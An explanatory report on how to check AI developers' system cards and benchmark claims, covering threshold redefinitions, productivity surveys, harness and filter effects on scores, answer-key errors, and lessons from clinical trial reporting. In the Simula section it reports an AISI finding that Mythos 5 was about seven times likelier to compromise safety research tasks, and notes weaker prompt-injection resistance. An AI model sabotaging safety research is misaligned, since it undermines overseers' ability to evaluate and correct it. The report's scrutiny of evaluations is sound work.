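A table of results should record definitions as well as scores, because "below the CB-2 threshold" means different things in different cards. In the April 2026 card, Anthropic still asked whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Starting with the Opus 4.8 card in May, a model met the threshold only if it could replace scarce experts.

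Anthropic called this a clarification, and some evidence supports that. It had said in the April card that it would probably revise the wording. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help simply by making people more productive. It had meant something much larger, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and had designed its tests to measure that. An earlier version of its policy had also described a similar standard. If the change was a clarification, Anthropic was writing down the rule it already applied. The revision also avoids a threshold that nearly every model would cross, which would be of little use.

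Even so, Mowshowitz was right that the new threshold is harder to cross. A model found to be below it could still have crossed the old one.

In the June card's summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model did not cross CB-2. Under the April wording, the quoted statement would come close to an admission that it did. Anthropic added the new biology filters to the public version, but acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it.

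 A checker should write the version of the policy beside each verdict: 3.1 for Mythos Preview and 3.3 for Mythos 5.

### Four times as productive

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported asking technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean suits ratios. For 2× and 8×, it is 4×.) Anthropic gave neither the question nor the number of people who answered. In its next card, it described the survey as an opt-in poll with 130 responses. That is enough to keep random error fairly small, but people who like working with AI may have been more likely to respond.

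Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity falls well short of its threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It combined the survey result with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and concluded that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Anthropic did not publish the elasticity, but a reader can estimate it. If progress equals productivity raised to a power *ε*, and a 40-fold gain is needed to double progress, then

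*ε* = ln 2/ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

On this simple reading, Anthropic believed that progress was about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got a much higher number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he interprets the survey result as "serial labor acceleration", as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He estimates the speed of research as

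labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

With four times the labour and the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff would not affect. Overall progress is therefore

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. Doubling it would require research to go 2.5 times as fast, and so a labour speed-up of 2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3. That is only a little above 4×, whereas Anthropic's figure was about 40×.

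Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting those into his formula changes the answer a great deal:

| Labour exponent | Progress if labour is 4× faster | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

At the top of that range, a true fourfold speed-up would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, while at the bottom, the result for a fourfold speed-up agrees with Anthropic's result.

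Greenblatt doesn't believe the fourfold figure, though. He guesses that the speed-up is about 1.55×, which in his formula makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He suspects that the staff estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI, rather than how much less they would accomplish. Suppose an employee spends half of each week on coding that would take seven times as long without AI, and half on work that AI doesn't affect. Redoing that week without AI would take (0.5 × 7) + 0.5 = 4 weeks. But without AI the employee would have skipped much of the coding, so the real loss would be less than fourfold.

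His main complaint is that readers can't tell which meaning Anthropic had in mind. If it meant a true fourfold speed-up, its models were close to the threshold. If the survey mostly captured a general impression, it is weak evidence either way, and Anthropic should have said so. This complaint seems right, and publishing the survey question would have largely resolved it. The decision didn't depend on the survey, since Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience that the model could not replace its researchers, especially the senior ones.

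A smaller survey in the April card has a similar problem. One of 18 staff thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this count was too high, because staff had lowered their answers to the previous survey after follow-up conversations. It didn't hold those conversations this time, so the two surveys aren't comparable. By the June card, Anthropic was withholding most of its figures on how much AI sped up its staff, so outsiders could no longer follow the trend.

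### Comparing whole cards

A team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the entire Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, all taken as whole documents. The team did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS reports* lists the full study as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

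Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal harnesses or private tests, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination (test questions that had leaked into training data). But Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which only a comparison with its older cards could show.

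Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic quietly reported results that had got worse under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also lists weaker resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and poorer handling of self-harm. It argues that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions.

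This criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic mentioned the self-harm regressions in the card's executive summary. The prompt injection results were mixed, and Mythos 5 had the best score yet on one outside benchmark. The sevenfold increase supports the criticism better, because Anthropic left it out of the executive summary. But Simula's summary gives only the ratio, and an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something very different from one from 10% to 70%.

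Simula also criticises Anthropic for a safeguard that made the model worse at certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had written in the card's first edition that its safeguards against helping to develop rival AI models "will not be visible to the user". This disclosed the practice in general, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguard and rewrote the card to match. The public apps now pass such requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The current card therefore describes a different safeguard from the one Simula criticises, so an analysis like this needs to state which edition it used.

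### Finding the old version

All of these comparisons require old copies, which developers don't always make easy to find. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, by the software company Bike4Mind, notes that Anthropic's link to the Fable 5 card redirects to a PDF. The same link can therefore lead to different editions at different times, and Bike4Mind keeps its own copy. Anthropic's server still holds the first editions of some cards, including those for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but a reader needs the exact address.

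Change trackers save copies automatically. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers policies and safety documents from 59 AI platforms. For each copy, it records the time and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same edition. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard run by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and violations of them. Such a record is useful in a case like CB-2, where the policy changed but the scores stayed the same.

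A tracker can show that a file changed much more reliably than what the change means. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) counts 251 modified sentences between copies from July 8 and July 14. Nearly all differed only in spacing, punctuation or page numbers. The important change was a new changelog, in which Anthropic recorded a July 10 update to the BrowseComp section with instructions for reproducing the result through its public API. ConductAtlas dated the change to July 14, the day it detected it, and its comparison page doesn't show the changed sentences because both copies are PDFs.

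Some recorded changes never happened. In August 2026 ConductAtlas logged an edit to OpenAI's GPT-5 card, but it withdrew the record in October after its improved software found that the two copies had identical text (*Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor*, 2026). The older software had mistaken something like a menu or a list of related articles for part of the document. A September record for the same page describes the removal of a reference to a security incident, but ConductAtlas (2026) classed the change as a minor editorial update, in which OpenAI replaced one article link with three others.

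Documents are much easier to compare when a developer publishes them in a plain format and includes their history. Anthropic has a page that does this for its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives Claude in its chat app. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, used Claude to split that page into a separate file for each model and load the files into git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Anyone can now run a single command to see which words Anthropic changed in a prompt and when.

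## Do reported scores hold when someone else runs the test?

Comparing documents can show that two figures differ, but only rerunning the test can show whether either one holds. On simple question-and-answer benchmarks, outside testers have mostly reproduced developers' reported scores. But on tests where a model uses tools or works for hours, two careful testers can get very different scores from the same model.

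### Eight scores on one science test

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Epoch AI compared published GPQA scores for eight models, one per developer, with the scores from its own runs. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.)

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
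|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch used a z-test, which divides the difference by the standard error and counts the difference as significant if the result, *z*, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For GPT-5, *z* = (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55. All eight differences had a *z* between −1 and 1, so none was significant. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

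The test treats Epoch's score as uncertain and the developer's as exact, although the developer's score also came from a limited number of answers. If both scores for GPT-5 have a standard error of 2.2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1,

and *z* falls to 0.39. Ignoring the developer's error makes false alarms more common. When two equally noisy scores differ only by chance, Epoch's test finds a significant difference 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Over eight comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77% instead of 34%. Since Epoch found no significant differences even so, this flaw did not affect its conclusion.

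The test is also too lenient, because Epoch's standard error includes variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though both sides used the same 198. For a single run at 84.5%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.57 points. Epoch's 2.2 is lower, presumably because it averaged several runs. If it averaged many, nearly all of the 2.2 comes from the choice of questions, and a new run on the same questions would typically vary by only √(2.57² − 2.2²) ≈ 1.3 points. GPT-5's difference of 1.2 points would still be unremarkable, but Epoch's test would also fail to flag a difference of 4 points, which would be hard to explain by chance.

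The comparison is therefore good evidence against large exaggerations but weak evidence against small ones. Leaving out Mistral, six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch's, and the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher across all seven. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more would be higher about one time in 16, so this is only slight evidence that developers choose favourable settings. Epoch cautions that its results cover one benchmark and one model per developer, and that its own method could be biased.

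GPQA is also unusually easy to rerun, because the questions are public and multiple choice, with one correct answer each. Newer models score close to the maximum. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test.

Results also match on some harder tests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from an independent testing company, lists 95.00% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's card lists 95%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Vals got 80.5% and Anthropic got 84.3%. The two used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

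### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known failure to match a developer's score involved FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve about 25% of them. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own results in April 2025 and got a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

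Chance can't explain a difference that large. With about 300 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the results were about five standard errors apart. Dataconomy (2025) gave two possible explanations: differences in the test settings and in the version of o3. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the model exceeded 25% when it used a very large amount of computing power during the test. Both scores may therefore have been correct for the systems that produced them, although Epoch's was more useful to customers.

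A similar dispute in 2026 concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this poor result to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that any customer can use, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth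 as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored. But OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score came from a semi-private set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps for official tests. The public games are easier by design. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private set. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was 0.59 times its public one. If that ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, since the ratio might have changed with the settings.

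François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's main point. Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways, and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
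|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score with the standard harness but almost none with OpenAI's settings. A tester using the standard harness at low effort could have reported 17.5% for a model that OpenAI advertised at 99.9%, and neither figure would be a mistake.

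Astra's 99.9% was widely reported alongside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison itself. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

OpenAI's own figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6% in the draft launch post it gave to journalists to 99.99% in the live one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). ARC Prize's results show 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better run. OpenAI said in the post that its scores were the maximum at any effort level. Choosing the best of six runs favours lucky ones, but all six scores here were so high that it hardly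 matters.

### Other reasons for different scores

Results on OfficeQA Pro show that a harness can affect the gap between two models as well as their scores. The test consists of questions about old US Treasury documents. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and 48.1% when Databricks, which made the test, supplied them as images. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by less than a point in Anthropic's version. In Databricks' version, Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, beat Opus 4.8 by almost ten points.

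The number of attempts matters because a developer can summarise repeated attempts in several ways. Mythos 5 tried each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of office and web tools, three times. It succeeded in 61.7% of attempts, solving 66.7% of the tasks at least once and 58.3% all three times. Someone who got exactly the same results could therefore report a score that differs by about eight points if they summarised them another way. On multiple-choice tests, a developer can also ask each question many times and submit the most common answer. Epoch found no sign of this in the GPQA scores.

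Many tests now use an AI model as the grader. DRACO, a set of research questions from the search company Perplexity, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Google has since withdrawn that model, so Anthropic used Opus 4.6 instead. Perplexity's researchers had found that changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Anthropic therefore warned readers not to compare its scores with the original ones.

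Testers may also openly use different sets of tasks. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild 200 programs from their finished versions, and automatic tests check the result. Anthropic left out 34 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the automatic tests. The exclusion is reasonable, but someone who runs all 200 tasks should expect a different score.

The model a developer tests may differ from the one customers can use. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the results had been "fudged". Llama 4 Maverick had the largest positive difference in Epoch's GPQA comparison, at 2.8 points, but that is too small to confirm anything.

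Random variation is largest on small tests. During the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), that part has 43 problems, two of them public. The three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 private problems, so the first change, a fall of almost ten points, is a difference of four problems. OpenAI described its revisions in general as fixes and said that most tests have a few points of noise. Scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may not have rerun any tests for Fable 5.1.

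When testers do use the same set-up, their scores can be close. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, ran GPT-5.5 with a public harness and got 81%. Anthropic ran it with the same harness and effort level on its own computers and got 83%. The two-point difference amounts to less than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

### Scoring the model or the product

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 caused a new kind of problem, because the model did not always answer testers' questions. Its filters caught many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered these instead. Customers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had turned on an option to pass the request to Opus 4.8. Outsiders could not avoid the filters by testing Mythos 5, since it was not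 public.

Testers therefore had to choose between scoring the model, which is more useful for assessing its dangers, and scoring the product, which matters more to customers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company with early access, scored the product. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests, and on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. The rate was 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Anthropic reported a rate of under 5% of sessions. These rates are compatible because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than most people's conversations. Fable 5 ranked first in the index with a blended score of 64.9.

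Vals AI published Fable 5's scores with and without Opus 4.8's answers. The overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% with them to 74.92% with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th, so Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 38% of the questions. The 93.18% is close to the 94.1% that Mythos 5 scored without the filters, but mostly because Opus 4.8 is also good at GPQA.

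Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 helped, for a combined score of 22.0%. That combined score does not quite match the refusal rate. If Opus 4.8 had helped with 35% of tasks, the combined score would be 21.0%. A score of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 helped with about 15%, so the paper may count refusals differently from tasks with help.

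ARC Prize chose not to run its official tests. Anthropic required users to let it keep their requests for 30 days, but ARC Prize does not allow companies to keep any record of its semi-private tasks.

The problem continued with later models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail about one test, SRE Bench, to calculate three different scores from a single run. Older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Vals reported 22.90% with this help and 10.69% without it, which correspond to 60 and 28 successes.

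| What the score measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The product, including help from older models | 60/262 | 22.9% |
| Tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone, out of all tasks | 28/262 | 10.7% |
| Tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone, out of those without help | 28/67 | 41.8% |

Of the three figures, 41.8% is the closest to a measure of the model's ability, but it may be too high or too low because the 67 tasks left after filtering may be easier or harder than the rest.

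Filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then rereleased it with a different cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test fell by about ten points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, which the new filter often misclassified as hacking. On a separate test of professional work, the model solved almost as many tasks as before (243 of 480, compared with 246). Someone who reran the software test after the rerelease would not have reproduced the June score, even with an identical harness.

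### When the benchmark is wrong

A second run can't reveal a mistake in the answer key, because every tester uses the same key. FrontierMath had many such mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it began to check them by hand. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

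Scores rose for all the models that Epoch rescored, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch's posts as collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This is the expected result if the errors affected every model alike. Suppose 42% of a test's problems are marked wrong whatever the model answers, and these are no easier or harder than the others. A model that can solve 80% of the problems would then score 46%, and one that can solve 60% would score 35%. The ranking is still correct, but the difference between the models shrinks from 20 points to about 12. No model could score above 58%, so developers might think the test was still far from solved when the best models could already solve nearly all of it.

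OpenAI and Epoch both tested o3 on the uncorrected benchmark, so o3 was probably better at these problems than either score suggested. The audit doesn't explain why the two scores differed.

Correcting errors in a benchmark can change how models rank. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Koyejo, Truong and colleagues searched for flawed questions. They looked for questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across many models, then asked a language model to help decide which ones people should review. In nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had real flaws. One test accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" as wrong. An error like this can change a ranking because it penalises only the models that write their answers in a certain way. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the corrections.

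Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath online and labelled it as old, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to. Composite scores need version labels too. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists it at 60 on a later version of the index, with nine tests instead of ten, and by September Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 62.

### Which tests outsiders can rerun

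For some results, money is the only serious obstacle to rerunning the test. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified or run a commercial model on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total, which few universities could spend to check one score.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some other results, however much they spend. Many results in the Fable 5 card come from a model that is not public, from Anthropic's private tasks, or from problems too long for customers to submit.

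| Obstacle | Example | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Anyone who can pay |
| Private tasks | FrontierMath; semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | The benchmark's owner, or someone it trusts |
| Private tasks made by the developer | Anthropic's Real-World Finance v2 | The developer |
| Private model | Any test of Mythos 5 | Anthropic and its chosen partners |
| Limits on public access | The longest GraphWalks problems, which are too long for customers to submit | Anthropic |
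| Grader no longer available | DRACO with its original grader | Probably nobody |

Developers can't easily train on private tasks, but such tasks make everyone depend on the benchmark's owner. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch conceded that it had not communicated this arrangement clearly enough. This is a conflict of interest, though Epoch still published a score for o3 that was far below OpenAI's.

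Some results also come without the information needed to replicate them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test. OpenAI had changed the model's reported hallucination rate on that test from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Without the number of questions, a reader can't judge whether chance could explain a change of that size.

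### What a failed replication shows

Anthropic itself failed to replicate scores on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long business documents. Surge AI, which made the test, reported that Fable 5 fully met the requirements on 29.8% of tasks. Anthropic disclosed in the card that it got lower scores when it ran the test. Dishonesty is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had reason to want a high score and knew its model better than Surge did. One known difference is that Anthropic shortened files too large to submit, whereas Surge left them out.

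A failed replication shows that at least one thing differed between two runs, and the original score may still be correct. The checker should first work out whether chance alone could explain the gap. If not, the checker can change one setting at a time until the scores agree, or compare the results task by task. Differences concentrated in a few tasks often point to the cause, as with Fable 5's losses in debugging. If a large gap remains after both sides have used the same snapshot, harness, settings, tasks and grader, one of them made a mistake or described its test incorrectly. Outsiders can rarely match all of these, because they seldom have the snapshot the developer tested.

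Whether an outside laboratory's score is higher or lower than the developer's matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. A lower score may only mean that the laboratory used a worse harness, as the official ARC-AGI-3 results for Sol show. A clearly higher score is more serious because, unless it comes from chance, leaked answers or a faulty grader, the model can do something that the developer's test missed. The developer may then have released the model with too few safeguards.

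## What did clinical trials change about reporting, and did it work?

A large clinical trial takes years and thousands of patients, so few people can rerun one. Doctors therefore depend on the account written by whoever ran the trial, often the company that sells the drug. Over the past thirty years, journals and regulators have tried to make these accounts more complete and easier to check. Studies of several of these reforms have found mixed results.

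### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency or change what the trial was supposed to measure. For a long time, it could do both in the medical journals that doctors read.

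In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to find out how much difference this made. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the journals. Two reviews, *Reporting bias in medical research* and *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, give the breakdown:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
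|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had seen 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Reporting bias inflated the estimated benefit of some drugs much more than others. In *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, switching from the journals to the FDA's data reduced the estimated benefit of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 10% and that of nefazodone by 41%. The study also checked for missing trials with funnel plots, a standard method that plots each trial's result against its precision. If small, unsuccessful trials are missing, the plot should look lopsided, but the plots of the published trials looked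 normal for all 12 drugs. With only a few trials per drug, the plots were unlikely to reveal missing trials, but readers who had only the journals had few better tools.

### Registering the plan in advance

Leaving trials unpublished is one way to mislead readers. Another is outcome switching, in which researchers plan to measure one thing and report another without saying so. Trials usually have one or two primary outcomes, the results that decide whether the treatment worked, and a dozen or so secondary ones. Suppose that a drug does nothing and the researchers measure 14 unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

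1 − 0.975¹⁴ ≈ 30%.

Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure, but researchers who can choose their primary outcome after seeing the data are still much more likely to report a success.

Registration is meant to prevent this. Before a trial starts, researchers enter its design and the outcomes they plan to measure in a public database, which keeps dated copies of every later change. The US government opened one such registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. Editors enforce the registration rule by refusing papers, but many don't apply it strictly.

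*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

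Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to treat as primary after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on how many of those 12 also succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier rate. This is better evidence than the drop in successes, because it concerns the abuse that registration is supposed to stop. But it doesn't show that researchers in the earlier trials actually chose their outcomes this way.

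Other things changed around 2000 too. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one explanation, that newer trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would make it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit.

Harder tests in the later trials seem to explain little of the drop. Many of the earlier trials did measure things like blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. But a rough sort of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list shows a similar drop among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. About 7 of 14 of these succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

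The timing of the registrations is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be long after the trial began. Their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, when the registry opened. The researchers running those 18 trials made their public commitments after the trials had started.

The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the institute may prefer to fund trials of treatments doctors are uncertain about, while companies design trials to succeed. They say their study can't prove that registration caused the drop. None of the trials before 2000 were registered and all of the later ones were, so the effect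 of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes.

A follow-up to the antidepressant study avoids some of these problems, because the FDA's files show what happened in each trial. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

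| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Benefit over placebo, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Benefit over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The benefits are in standard deviations. The 2008 study had 3 of 36 negative trials reported accurately, not 4 of 37. One trial has probably moved from the positive group to the negative one, since the total reported accurately is 40 either way.)

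Reporting clearly improved, but the published benefit was still 21% too large, compared with 32% for the older drugs. Six of the 15 negative trials never appeared in a journal. Two others, neither of which had found a significant benefit, appeared only in a joint article. The article combined the two trials, didn't use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and opened with a significant result. Each trial's own results appeared only from the fifth page of the results section.

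In the follow-up's list of trials, none of the six unpublished trials has a registry number. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a registry number, but only one of the seven without. This fits the idea that a public record makes a trial harder to hide. But the unregistered trials may simply be older, from a time when fewer companies registered trials or published unfavourable results. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all eight badly reported trials concerned just two drugs, and a company probably makes one decision about how to publish a whole group of trials.

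Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but they name other possible causes. Drug companies had faced lawsuits over hidden trials, and the 2008 study and others like it had made antidepressants notorious. These pressures might have improved reporting a good deal even without the new rules.

### A checklist and the journals that endorsed it

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what an article about a randomised trial should contain, along with a diagram that accounts for every patient. The checklist includes the planned outcomes and any changes made after the trial began, with reasons. The 2025 revision has 30 items and a new section on open science, which covers where readers can find the registration, the protocol (the detailed plan), the statistical analysis plan and the data. The revision is too recent for there to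 be good evidence of its effects.

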